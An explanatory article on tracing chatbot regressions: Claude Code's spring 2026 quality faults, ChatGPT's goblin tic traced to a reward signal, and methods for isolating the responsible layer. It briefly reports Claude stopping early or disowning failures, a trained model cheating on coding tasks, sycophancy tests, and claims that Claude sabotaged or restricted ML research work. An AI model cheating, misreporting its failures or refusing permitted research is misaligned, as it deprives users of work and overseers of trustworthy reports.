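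A notice in the program explained the change, and Anthropic later made the setting easier to see, but most users stayed on medium. Anyone who missed the notice got poorer work from a model with the same name. One developer wrote in a reply to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on the forum Hacker News) that they hadn't known about the new default until the quality "nosedived", and that they lost about a day fixing the results. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

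### How lost reasoning became repetition

Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation history, so the model can later see why it made an edit. A prompt cache avoids processing this history again, but it drops the history of an idle session, so the model has to reprocess all of it when the user comes back. In an extreme case that Cherny gave, reported by InfoQ, this meant processing 900,000 tokens, which used a large part of the user's allowance. Anthropic therefore decided to clear the old reasoning once, when someone resumed a session that had been idle for over an hour.

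Because of a bug, the clearing stayed on for the rest of the session, so the API kept only the latest block of reasoning on every later request. Anthropic's *Context editing*, which documents this feature, explains that a tool result continues the current turn, but any other user message starts a new one. So if a user typed "check the tests too" while Claude was halfway through a job, the model lost its reasoning about that job.

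The bug deleted Claude's reasoning but kept its actions and their results. Suppose Claude is looking for the cause of a failed test. It opens a settings file, decides the settings are fine, and edits the code that handles dates. On the next turn, the history shows that it opened one file and edited another, but not what it concluded about either. Claude may well open the settings file again, reach the same conclusion, and lose that too. It may also undo the edit because it has no record of why it made it.

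The clearing, which was meant to make one request cheaper, also made many requests more expensive because each change to the history broke the match with the prompt cache. Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their limits sooner than expected.

Experiments on other models support this mechanism, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on multi-turn tasks that required tools, deleting the reasoning from all earlier turns but keeping the actions and results. Compared with complete histories, the change in success rate ranged from a gain of 3.9 percentage points to a loss of 51.3, and neither model size nor the amount deleted explained the difference. Some models went into loops. None of the eight was a Claude model, and the experiment always kept the current turn's reasoning,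 which the bug sometimes removed.

*DeepTool* (2026) found that models did better on all seven of its benchmarks when they kept their earlier reasoning, partly because they didn't have to repeatedly reconstruct the situation from tool outputs. But *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) reports that agents that reasoned afresh on each turn rarely broke a task's rules, even with all their earlier reasoning removed. Keeping the reasoning seemed to help more in longer episodes. Claude Code sessions that people return to after an hour are often long, so the bug probably affected sessions where earlier reasoning was most useful.

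### The length limits and the 3% drop

Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, tends to be wordy. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words, and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. The company had tested the line for several weeks and found no loss of quality in its evaluations.

While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and measured the effect with a broader set of evaluations than before. In one evaluation, the line caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew it on 20 April. The company says the line hurt performance "in combination with other prompt changes", so it might have been harmless in a different prompt.

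A drop of this size is hard to see. For a test with n tasks and a normal pass rate of p, the smallest change that counts as statistically significant is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, the threshold is 13.9 percentage points. MarginLab, an independent service that runs 50 coding tasks a day through Claude Code, uses almost the same threshold, 13.8 points, according to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*. Lowering the threshold to 3 points would require about 1,070 tasks, and even then a real drop of exactly 3 points would exceed it only about half the time. At 50 tasks a day, MarginLab would have run about 200 in the four days that the length limits were live.

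Small tests can miss much larger changes to the harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on 45 tasks with several versions and settings of Claude Code, and the model passed between 34 and 37 tasks every time. One version was a year old and used no reasoning tokens. Reasoning may matter little on these tasks, but the margin of error for 34 passes runs from 61% to 86%, so the test could have missed a serious drop in performance.

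Outsiders also raised at least one false alarm. On 12 April, the company BridgeMind announced that the accuracy of Opus 4.6 on its test had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. VentureBeat reports that this became one of the main pieces of evidence for the claim that Anthropic had weakened the model. But the two runs used different numbers of tasks, and *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) reports that scores on the tasks they shared had hardly changed.

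### Why the diagnosis took weeks

Anthropic began looking into complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from the normal variation in user feedback. Only the first two changes overlapped, from 26 March to 7 April, but the overlap made their effects harder to separate. A user on medium effort might get careless edits, a user on high effort might get repetition after leaving a session idle, and a user on high effort with short sessions might see nothing wrong. An average over all of them would show a mild, shifting decline with no obvious starting date. When Anthropic fixed the effort setting on 7 April, users returning to idle sessions would have kept complaining, which could have made the fix look like a failure.

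Two unrelated experiments made the reasoning bug especially hard to reproduce. One, which ran only inside the company, concerned message queuing. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version.

The change had passed reviews by people and software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. None of these caught the fault, which appeared only after an hour of inactivity. After the complaints, Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The company later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not.

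Anthropic called stale sessions a "corner case". Willison (2026) had 11 of them open when he read the postmortem, and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. If many customers work this way, a test suite of fresh sessions misses much of the product's real use.

Anthropic says it could confirm immediately that the API and the servers that run the models were unaffected. The API gives access to the same models without Claude Code's harness, so normal results there are evidence against a fault in the weights. The problems also affected the Claude Agent SDK (a kit for building agents) and Claude Cowork, which suggests a fault in something these products share with Claude Code. The API was unaffected only in a narrow sense, because it carried out Claude Code's requests for medium effort and for the deletion of reasoning, and would presumably have done the same for any other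 customer who sent them.

### Laurenzo's session logs

The most detailed outside evidence was a complaint on GitHub in early April. LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) attributes it to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. She argued that Claude had stopped researching code before changing it and could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. The data came from Ben Vanik, who published the full analysis in *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). It covers 6,852 session files and 234,760 tool calls from 30 January to 1 April.

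| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| Visible changes of mind ("oh wait") per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These are counts of behavior, so they are better evidence than a general impression that Claude had become stupid. The dates don't align closely with Anthropic's three causes, though InfoQ thinks the symptoms do. Most of the fall in reading came in February, before any of the three changes. The last column ends three days before the reasoning bug appeared, and the length limits also came after the data. So only the lower effort setting could have affected these counts much, and it can't have started the decline.

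The analysis has several weaknesses. Claude wrote it, at Vanik's request. The figures for the good period come from only about 1,200 edits, compared with about 15,000 for 8 to 23 March. The work also changed, as Vanik ran one to three sessions at once in February but five to ten or more in early March, across more projects. The analysis also emphasizes that a script caught Claude trying to stop early or disown a failure 173 times after 8 March and never before. But the script seems to have been written in response to those failures, in which case the earlier zero is weak evidence that Claude behaved better before that date.

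Its main suspected cause was a setting that hid Claude's reasoning from the logs, which Anthropic introduced in stages in early March as the complaints grew. Cherny replied that this setting affected only the display. He pointed instead to the lower default effort and to "adaptive thinking", which arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and lets the model decide how long to reason. Of these two, adaptive thinking fits the timing much better. Vanik had estimated the length of the hidden reasoning from a signature attached to each block, and by this measure it had already fallen by about 67% by late February.

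Cherny then read five transcripts from another user who was still having trouble. In a further post as bcherny, he reported that every request had used high effort, so the default effort setting was not the cause. Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number, but had been correct on turns with deep reasoning. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested temporarily switching it off. One user said this made a huge difference, but the user whose transcripts he had read soon reported more poor results.

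The postmortem covers three changes and doesn't mention adaptive thinking. Willison concluded from the postmortem that the models "were not to blame", which is fair for those three changes. Adaptive thinking is harder to attribute to either the deployment or the model, because the harness switches it on but the trained model determines when reasoning is skipped. It may have been a fourth cause, and the only one involving the model's weights.

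The reported size of the decline also varied widely. In *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, Nolan (2026) reports that the head of the security firm TrustedSec said his team had measured a 47% drop in code quality. Anthropic's 3% figure measures the effect of one prompt line on one evaluation, so the two figures don't contradict each other. Anthropic gave no comparable figure for the reasoning bug or for all the changes together.

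### Changes to testing and release

Anthropic's measures are well suited to the third fault. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to continue the line-by-line ablations. It also built tools that make prompt changes easier to review, and told its developers to apply changes meant for one model only to that model. Anthropic had added the length limits because Opus 4.7 was wordy, but they also applied to two older models.

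Anthropic will add a trial period and a gradual release for any change that might make Claude less capable. During a gradual release, engineers can compare users with and without the change in the same week, which removes much of the confusion caused by overlapping dates. A gradual release might have helped with the effort setting, where tests had already found a small loss and Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind.

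More employees will also use the exact public version of Claude Code. That would have removed the internal queuing experiment as an obstacle, but not the display change, which hid the reasoning bug in public versions too. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a Hacker News discussion of the postmortem, one user asked why the extra quality evaluations Anthropic had promised after an earlier incident in September 2025 had not caught the bug.

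Counting how often the API clears reasoning might be a more direct remedy than a better evaluation. According to the documentation, when the API clears reasoning, its reply includes the number of turns cleared. A resumed session should have shown one clearing, while the faulty sessions would have shown repeated clearings. Counting them could have exposed the bug without anyone having to judge the quality of Claude's code.

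## ChatGPT's goblins, 2025 and 2026: a habit that came from training

ChatGPT kept comparing things to goblins, gremlins and other creatures. This was a milder fault than Grok's, because ChatGPT stayed on the user's subject. Early evidence pointed to a prompt, but the habit turned out to be in the model's weights as well. With Claude Code, by contrast, users suspected the model when most of the trouble was in the software around it. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as a recurrent expression "only weakly tied to local communicative need", which fits the goblins better than the word "topic" does. Finding the layer responsible is the same problem for a tic as for a topic.

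### The clue in the Nerdy personality

In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. OpenAI reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The company identified a cause only after GPT-5.4 came out in March 2026. By then, some users were complaining of goblins in "almost every conversation", according to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

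This time OpenAI's analysts looked at which personality, or preset tone, each user had chosen. One of the presets, "Nerdy", stood out.

| | Nerdy | All other responses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ChatGPT responses | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| Share of "goblin" mentions | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Share of mentions ÷ share of responses | 26.7 | 0.34 |

Goblins appeared in Nerdy responses at about 27 times the average rate for all responses, including the Nerdy ones. The rate was roughly 78 times as high as in the other responses alone (26.7 ÷ 0.34).

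This looks like a fault in a system prompt. The Nerdy prompt never mentions goblins in the parts that OpenAI published, but it instructs the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the world's strangeness. An engineer who switched a user from Nerdy to the default would expect nearly all the goblins to disappear. (The 78 may overstate the prompt's effect, because people who choose a nerdy chatbot may also ask more questions about fantasy games. OpenAI doesn't say that it excluded such questions.)

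But the prompt doesn't easily explain why mentions of goblins increased. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, they rose by 3,881.4% in Nerdy responses, to almost 40 times the earlier level, according to an OpenAI chart described in Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem*. If the prompt stayed the same over those months, something else must have changed, most likely the model.

More people using the Nerdy personality could also have raised the total, but that could not have raised the rate within the personality, which the chart seems to show rising steeply.

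### What the reward favored

OpenAI suspected the training that taught its models to adopt a personality. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same task, a reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. One of OpenAI's reward signals favored suitably nerdy answers.

The company had Codex compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward tended to score the creature answers higher in 76.2% of the datasets. Both groups of answers came from the same tasks, so a taste for fantasy games among Nerdy users can't explain the difference.

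OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the advantage. The smallest number of datasets that yields 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring creatures. If the reward had no bias for or against creatures and the datasets were independent, 16 or more of the 21 would favor creatures about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, although OpenAI apparently picked out the most suspicious of several reward signals, which makes a coincidence somewhat more likely.

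The audit also doesn't show that the reward favored the word itself. Playful answers may score well and happen to mention goblins more often. Replacing "goblin" with a duller word and scoring the answer again would distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI reports no such test. The effect on the model could be similar in both cases, because training reinforces the whole answer, including words that didn't raise its score.

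A reward can produce a much more extreme fixation. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that while Paul Christiano was at OpenAI, his team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Descriptions of wedding parties scored unusually high, and the model learned to steer every text toward a wedding party. According to Christiano, this happened because the scoring model was a weak judge of sentiment and was much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

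OpenAI could inspect the reward scores directly for the goblins, but the evidence for most overused words is weaker. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) describes how Juzek and Ward investigated "delve" and "intricate" and found no evidence that the models' architecture, raw training data or method of choosing each word was responsible. Their results were consistent with training on human preferences being the cause, but they left the question open.

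### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only to samples with the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared in other responses. OpenAI therefore tracked mentions during training, with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

This helps to explain why the prompt appeared to be the cause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that goblins appear in 0.78% of Nerdy samples and 0.01% of the others, and that training multiplies both rates by ten, to 7.8% and 0.1%. An engineer who compares the two conditions will find a ratio of 78 both before and after training. That comparison shows that the prompt matters, but only comparing the old model with the new one would reveal the change in the weights.

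In the finished product, the habit spread less evenly across personalities. In the same chart, mentions rose by 737.3% for "Quirky" and 452.9% for "Cynical", but changed little or fell slightly for "Professional" and "Efficient". Perhaps a prompt that asks for a businesslike tone keeps creature metaphors out even when the model has become more prone to them. OpenAI doesn't explain why these figures differ from the nearly equal growth it saw during training.

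Experiments outside OpenAI suggest that a habit learned under one system prompt doesn't always appear under others. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small open models on replies that all mentioned goblins. They used one fixed system prompt for each training run, then tested the model under others. One of the training prompts was the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt. In some runs, they first taught the model the same habit with no system prompt.

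| Training | Goblins under the persona prompt | Goblins under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under a persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under a persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training under a persona prompt alone barely affected the model's other replies. When the model already had the habit in general, the same training raised the rate under other prompts by about 22 percentage points. If ChatGPT works similarly, occasional mentions of goblins in ordinary conversation would have made it easier for the Nerdy training to spread the habit.

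These models learned by imitating examples, however, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning. In the paper's one reinforcement learning experiment, a model trained under a programmer's prompt learned to cheat on coding tasks, and the behavior spread widely. The model cheated 49.8% of the time under that prompt and 53.6% under one that forbade cheating. This supports OpenAI's general claim about transfer, though cheating is a different behavior from favoring a word.

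OpenAI also describes how later training could have strengthened the habit:

1. The reward favors a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain goblins.
2. The model writes goblins more often in its practice answers.
3. Some practice answers become examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the texts it is given.
4. The fine-tuned model produces goblins more readily, and its answers can supply the next set of examples.

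After the third step, a new model can learn the habit from the examples alone, without the reward. If those examples don't include the Nerdy prompt, the habit need not be limited to that personality.

OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and it found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become tic words. It doesn't say what share of the data these examples made up or how many came from Nerdy training. The loop is a plausible account of how the habit grew, but nobody outside the company can tell how much each step contributed.

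### GPT-5.5, a model without the personality

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins under GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. If the responses still using Nerdy had instead mentioned them at the same rate as other responses, the total would have dropped by about two-thirds. GPT-5.5 launched without the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses. The Nerdy prompt can't have caused GPT-5.5's mentions, because the model wasn't receiving it.

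Arena, a site where people compare models, independently confirmed the habit and posted a plot of how often successive GPT models used "goblin", "gremlin", "troll" and similar words. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post from late April, quotes Arena as saying that it had no instruction about gremlins on its side. Arena's visitors were presumably using the models without ChatGPT's prompts and personalities, so a habit that also appeared there probably came from the weights.

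That post nevertheless describes about an hour of mostly failed attempts to elicit goblins through the API. Asked ten times for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. It also mentioned no goblins in ten replies about what it would like to discuss in a conversation on fantasy and adventure. The post treats these results as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human feedback. A note added after OpenAI published its explanation concedes that the blogger Scott Alexander was right. Alexander had guessed that a few human raters liked goblin imagery and that training exaggerated their taste. OpenAI's account supports the claim about exaggeration but does not mention such raters.

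The probes were a poor test of the habit. It showed up in metaphors, and a one-word answer is too short to contain one. Ten attempts are also too few to detect a rare word. If 1% of replies mention a goblin, ten replies will include no mention about 90% of the time, and it takes about 300 replies to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

ChatGPT's mentions of goblins also grew much more gradually than Grok's replies about South Africa, which began overnight. They increased with GPT-5.1 in November, then with GPT-5.4 in March, and again with GPT-5.5. A rise that follows model releases suggests that the cause is in the weights, though a release can also bring new prompts. Such a rise is easy to overlook because each version seems only a little odder than the last. Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Northeastern Global News that companies have little influence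 over a training run once it starts and may discover an unwanted habit only months later.

### Suppressing the habit and removing its source

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees who tried the model in Codex immediately noticed the goblins, and OpenAI added a line to the prompt. The line forbids talk of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request (quoted in Willison, 2026). Gizmodo noted that the line appeared twice.

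Someone who tested Codex with and without the line might find that goblins appeared only when it was missing. That would show that a prompt can control the habit, but not that a prompt caused it. To show that a prompt caused a behavior, an engineer has to find text that was already there when the behavior began and show that removing it stops the behavior. OpenAI added the Codex line after the goblins had appeared, so the line can't have caused them.

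The line alone was also weak evidence that the model had a problem. One commenter on *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* suggested that a tester had seen the model call a few software bugs "gremlins", an old term for mysterious technical faults, and had overreacted. Another replied that this didn't explain the pigeons. Arena's plot was better evidence than either argument because it was based on what the models wrote.

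Such a line also doesn't change the model for anyone who uses it without the Codex prompt. To address the source, OpenAI removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered training data that contained creature words. These measures can only help models trained afterwards, and OpenAI's post gives no results from such a model. Because OpenAI took both steps, a later drop in goblin mentions would not show whether either step alone was enough.

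Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to confine a habit to one prompt during training. They added a penalty for changes in how the model responds when it has no system prompt. In one of their small models, the penalty reduced the rate of goblin mentions under prompts other than the training prompt from 39.4% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose from 56% to 61%. A company could in principle use such a penalty to keep a playful personality without making the standard chatbot playful too. However, the goblin result comes from imitation training, and OpenAI hasn't said whether it tried anything similar.

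### Where the first goblins came from

Reinforcement learning can favor an answer only if the model already produces it, so ChatGPT must have mentioned goblins at least occasionally before the Nerdy reward took effect. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have started before GPT-5.1. Ace Linguist (2026), a language blog, describes its author's own chats, where goblins and gremlins seem to start with GPT-4o, which is more than a year older than GPT-5.1. The author couldn't easily check which model had written some of the replies, and one person's chats may not be typical. But Gizmodo also reports that some users had noticed the creatures for at least a year.

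Ace Linguist suggests the habit may have come from Tumblr, a blogging site where users often call themselves goblins, and cites a reported 2024 deal that would have let OpenAI train on its posts. Old programming humor, which is full of gnomes and similar creatures, is another possible source. Neither theory has much evidence, and both could be partly right.

The most direct test of OpenAI's explanation would be to train the same model twice, once with the Nerdy reward and once without it, and compare how often each version mentions goblins. That would be very expensive for a full-sized model, and OpenAI doesn't report doing it. It could more easily publish the rates behind its percentages, which would show how common the goblins were.

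## How to find the layer responsible

A company whose chatbot keeps bringing up lighthouses has the logs, the old prompts and usually the old weights, so it can test any layer it suspects. The order of the tests matters, because the early ones are cheap and can make many of the expensive ones unnecessary. A reasonable order is:

1. Confirm that the topic has become more common in replies to unrelated requests.
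2. Compare the start of the rise with the log of changes.
3. Split the rate by product, model version, prompt version, region and account.
4. Replay logged requests, with their original search results, and see whether the topic comes back.
5. Swap one layer at a time for an older or neutral version.
6. Remove lines from the suspect layer to find the ones that matter.
7. Roll back the suspect change for real users and check that the topic goes away.

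The first three steps only examine records. They can produce suspects, but it takes an experiment to prove a cause.

### From the alarm to a suspect

The fixation ratio is enough for the first step, provided the counting method hasn't changed. If a small model labels the topic of each reply, updating that model can raise the ratio by itself, so it's worth running the current version on last month's replies too. Engineers should count accounts as well as replies, because three people writing novels about lighthouse keepers can produce a thousand mentions with requests like "write the next chapter", which look unrelated to lighthouses. A confirmed rise shows that something has changed but not where, and the change may be outside the company.

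In the second step, the more precisely engineers can date the start of the rise, the fewer changes they have to check. If a company makes twenty changes a day to its prompts, code, search index, settings and models, about one falls within a given hour and 140 within a given week. The change log has to cover everything that can alter a request. In July 2025, for example, a code change brought back Grok's old instructions while the prompt file stayed the same.

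A change made just before the topic started appearing is worth testing, but a news story or a second change may have arrived in the same hour. An earlier change could also be responsible, because a bad line in a prompt can have no effect for weeks, until a new model arrives that follows it more literally.

Splitting the rate then shows which users the fault reaches.

| Where the topic appears | Main suspects |
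|---|---|
| One product, whichever model answers | That product's prompt or software |
| One model, in every product | The weights |
| One prompt version | The prompt, or a model that launched with it |
| One region | A cache, or a release that has reached only that region |
| Only accounts with a history | Memory and other personal material |

Comparing groups of users can mislead when two things change for the same people. If only users of the new model get the new prompt, splitting the data by model will give the same result as splitting it by prompt. Similarly, two of Claude Code's three faults in spring 2026 overlapped for almost two weeks, which made them harder to tell apart. A large difference between groups can also show only part of the cause. ChatGPT's Nerdy personality accounted for two-thirds of the goblin mentions, but the model's weights had changed too.

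The log should label each reply with the model that wrote it, which may differ from the model the user selected. Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) tells the model that a safeguard may have redirected a user from Fable 5 to Opus 5, which happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose Opus 5 began mentioning lighthouses in 4% of its replies, and wrote 5% of the replies that Fable 5's users received. A split by selected model would show a rise of only 0.2 percentage points for Fable 5. Users can also switch models in mid-conversation, so one label per conversation is not enough.

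### Replaying logged requests

A reliable replay requires an accurate record of the rendered request. PiebaldAI, which tracks Claude Code's prompts on GitHub, points out that the program has no single system prompt. Claude Code adds large portions depending on the environment and configuration, and uses separate prompts for built-in agents and for tasks such as titling a session. An engineer who reconstructs a request from the template may therefore leave out the passage that caused the problem.

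The replay should also use the original search results. If the topic came from a news story, a search run a week later may return different pages. The topic then won't appear, and the engineer may wrongly conclude that the request was harmless. Settings such as the amount of reasoning must also match, and the replay must bypass any cache of finished answers.

Replaying only the requests that went wrong can make an unchanged fault look nearly fixed. Suppose the chatbot mentions lighthouses in 4% of its replies, whatever the request. If an engineer collects 50 requests whose replies mentioned lighthouses and replays each one once, on average only two of the new replies will mention them, even though the rate is still 4%. Replaying a random sample of all requests unrelated to the topic from the affected period avoids this problem.

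Long conversations can also mislead, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input. If those replies mention lighthouses, even a sound model may carry on with the subject. Anthropic uses this effect in its safety tests by having new models continue real conversations that older models had begun. In a test for sycophancy, Opus 4.5 corrected course only 10% of the time, though it performed very well in conversations it had conducted from the start. Anthropic hadn't selected the older conversations for bad replies, so some may have needed little correction. It is therefore best to cut a logged conversation off just before the topic first appears.

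If replayed requests bring the topic back at about the rate seen in the logs, the request and the model are enough to produce it, and engineers don't need to investigate stored answers or filters. They still don't know which part of the request matters, or whether the model does. If the topic doesn't come back, the log may be incomplete, the fault may lie in how the servers ran the model, or engineers may have run too few replays.

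### Swapping one layer at a time

The next step is to change one layer and keep the others the same. Engineers can replace search results with neutral pages, empty the user's memory, delete injected text, or restore last week's prompt or model. If two layers might be responsible, it's best to test every combination of changing and keeping them.

In this invented example, a company releases a new prompt and a new model in the same week. Its engineers take 1,000 requests unrelated to lighthouses, replay them with all four combinations of the old and new prompts and models, and count the replies that mention lighthouses. The table shows two possible outcomes.

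| Prompt | Model | Outcome A: prompt effect | Outcome B: interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 2 | 2 |
| Old | New | 3 | 3 |
| New | Old | 41 | 4 |
| New | New | 44 | 44 |

A and B would look the same to users, because in both the count rose from 2 per thousand before the release to 44 after it. In A, the new prompt adds 39 mentions with the old model and 41 with the new one, while the new model adds only 1 with the old prompt and 3 with the new one, so the prompt is the cause. In B, the new prompt adds 2 mentions with the old model and 41 with the new one, so its effect depends on the model.

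A simple calculation measures this dependence:

interaction = (new prompt, new model) − (old prompt, new model) − (new prompt, old model) + (old prompt, old model)

For A, this gives 44 − 3 − 41 + 2 = 2. For B, it gives 44 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 39. When the rates are low, the margin of error is roughly 1.96 times the square root of the total number of mentions. The margin is 19 for A, so an interaction of 2 could easily be chance. For B it is 14, so an interaction of 39 is unlikely to be chance.

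In outcome B, each new part appears harmless when engineers add it alone to the old system. But when they start from the new system and restore one old part at a time, the count falls from 44 to 3 or 4, so each new part appears to be the cause. Restoring either old part would fix the problem, so the company can choose whichever is cheaper.

Whether the counts show an interaction can depend on whether you compare differences or ratios. If the four counts are 2, 4, 20 and 40, the formula gives 18, with a margin of 16, which suggests an interaction. The ratios show none, because changing the prompt multiplies the rate by ten with either model, and changing the model doubles it with either prompt. Mentions of goblins followed a somewhat similar pattern during training, rising by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. It is safest to report all four counts.

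None of this shows what a third model would do with the new prompt. The number of combinations also grows quickly with each suspected component. Five components with two versions each make 32 combinations, or 32,000 replays at 1,000 per combination, so it makes sense to start with the steps that take the least work.

### How many replays are enough

A rare behavior can easily stay hidden in a small test. If a topic appears in a share p of replies, the chance of not seeing it in n independent replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, n has to be at least

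ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

| True rate | Replays for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the topic appears in none of n replays, the same formula implies that the true rate is probably below 3/n, at 95% confidence. The 3 comes from ln 0.05, which is about −3. The upper bound is about 1% after 300 replays without the topic and 0.3% after 1,000. An engineer who tries a prompt twenty times and never sees the topic has ruled out only rates above about 14%. The 3/n shortcut gives 15% here because it is slightly too high for small tests.

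Comparing two versions generally takes more replays than catching a behavior once. A test needs roughly 220 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 4% from one of 0.2%, and about 2,300 of each to have the same chance of telling 2% from 1%.

These figures are valid only if the replays are independent. Sending one request 299 times gives a lot of information about that request but little about the rest of the traffic. If a cache returns the same stored answer each time, the engineer has in effect run only one replay.

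### Removing lines and rolling back

Once the prompt seems the most likely cause, engineers can remove its lines one at a time. With 40 lines and the usual 5% significance threshold, about two harmless lines will appear to cause the fault by chance, so any line that stands out needs a second test on new requests. Removing half the prompt at a time is faster, narrowing 40 lines to one in about six rounds. But it can fail if two lines are each enough to cause the fault, a possibility that xAI's account of its July 2025 ablations did not rule out.

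If removing a line from the prompt makes the topic disappear, the line was necessary, at least in that prompt and with that model. Adding the line to the old prompt tests whether it was also sufficient.

Sometimes removing a line from the system prompt makes the problem worse because the line was suppressing a habit of the model, as the goblin line in Codex was. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, points to a line that tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". He calls the line a "hot fix" and guesses that the habit was hard to train out or that someone reported it too late.

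Rolling back the change is the only step that tests the diagnosis on current traffic. It works best when engineers roll back one component for a random half of users and compare the two halves, because a topic can also fade when the news moves on. They should check that the topic returns to its earlier rate, such as lighthouses appearing in 0.2% of unrelated replies, rather than to zero. If the topic is harmless, unlike Grok's posts about Hitler, they can get even stronger evidence by reintroducing the suspect change for a few users and seeing the topic return.

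Unlike rolling back to an earlier prompt, writing a better one doesn't test which layer is at fault, because a better prompt can also make up for a weakness in the model. Anthropic found that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and largely dealt with this weakness in the models by updating claude.ai's system prompt.

### What outsiders can test

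People outside the company can't replay other users' requests, but they can compare the app with the API, as long as they use the same model version and switch off memory and search. Anthropic's updates to its apps' system prompts don't apply to the API, so a topic that appears in the app but never in the API probably comes from the pipeline. Anthropic made the same comparison for Opus 5 and reports that the safety instructions on claude.ai improved the handling of harmful requests relative to the API without a system prompt. A topic that appears in both places suggests that the weights are responsible, though the app and the API also share servers and some software.

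Comparing the app with the API can't settle every suspicion about a company. In November 2026 the developer Pietro Schirano complained that Claude tried to sabotage machine learning research. Pearl (2026) reports in *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* that an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company doesn't degrade such answers "at serving time", but had limited some AI research skills while training Fable 5.2. If that is right, the app and the API should show the same weakness, because they share the weights. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 on the same tasks would be more useful.

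Outsiders also have partial change logs. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date changes to the API, and the company publishes old versions of its apps' prompts. Willison had Claude Code turn these prompts into a dated history, where anyone can see what changed between two models. Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code, but PiebaldAI lists changes to them with each release. These logs help to date a suspected change, but they don't include changes that were never published.

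Open weights allow a cleaner test, because several companies may host the same model. If a topic appears with one host but not others, that host has probably added a prompt, changed a setting or altered the weights. If it appears with all of them, and with a copy the tester runs without a system prompt, the cause is in the weights.

This raises the problem of whether two hosts really run the same model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, devised a test for this. The tester sends the same prompts to a trusted copy and to the host, then compares replies to each prompt token by token, counting the positions where they match. Then

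distance = average matches within the first sample + average matches within the second − 2 × average matches between the samples

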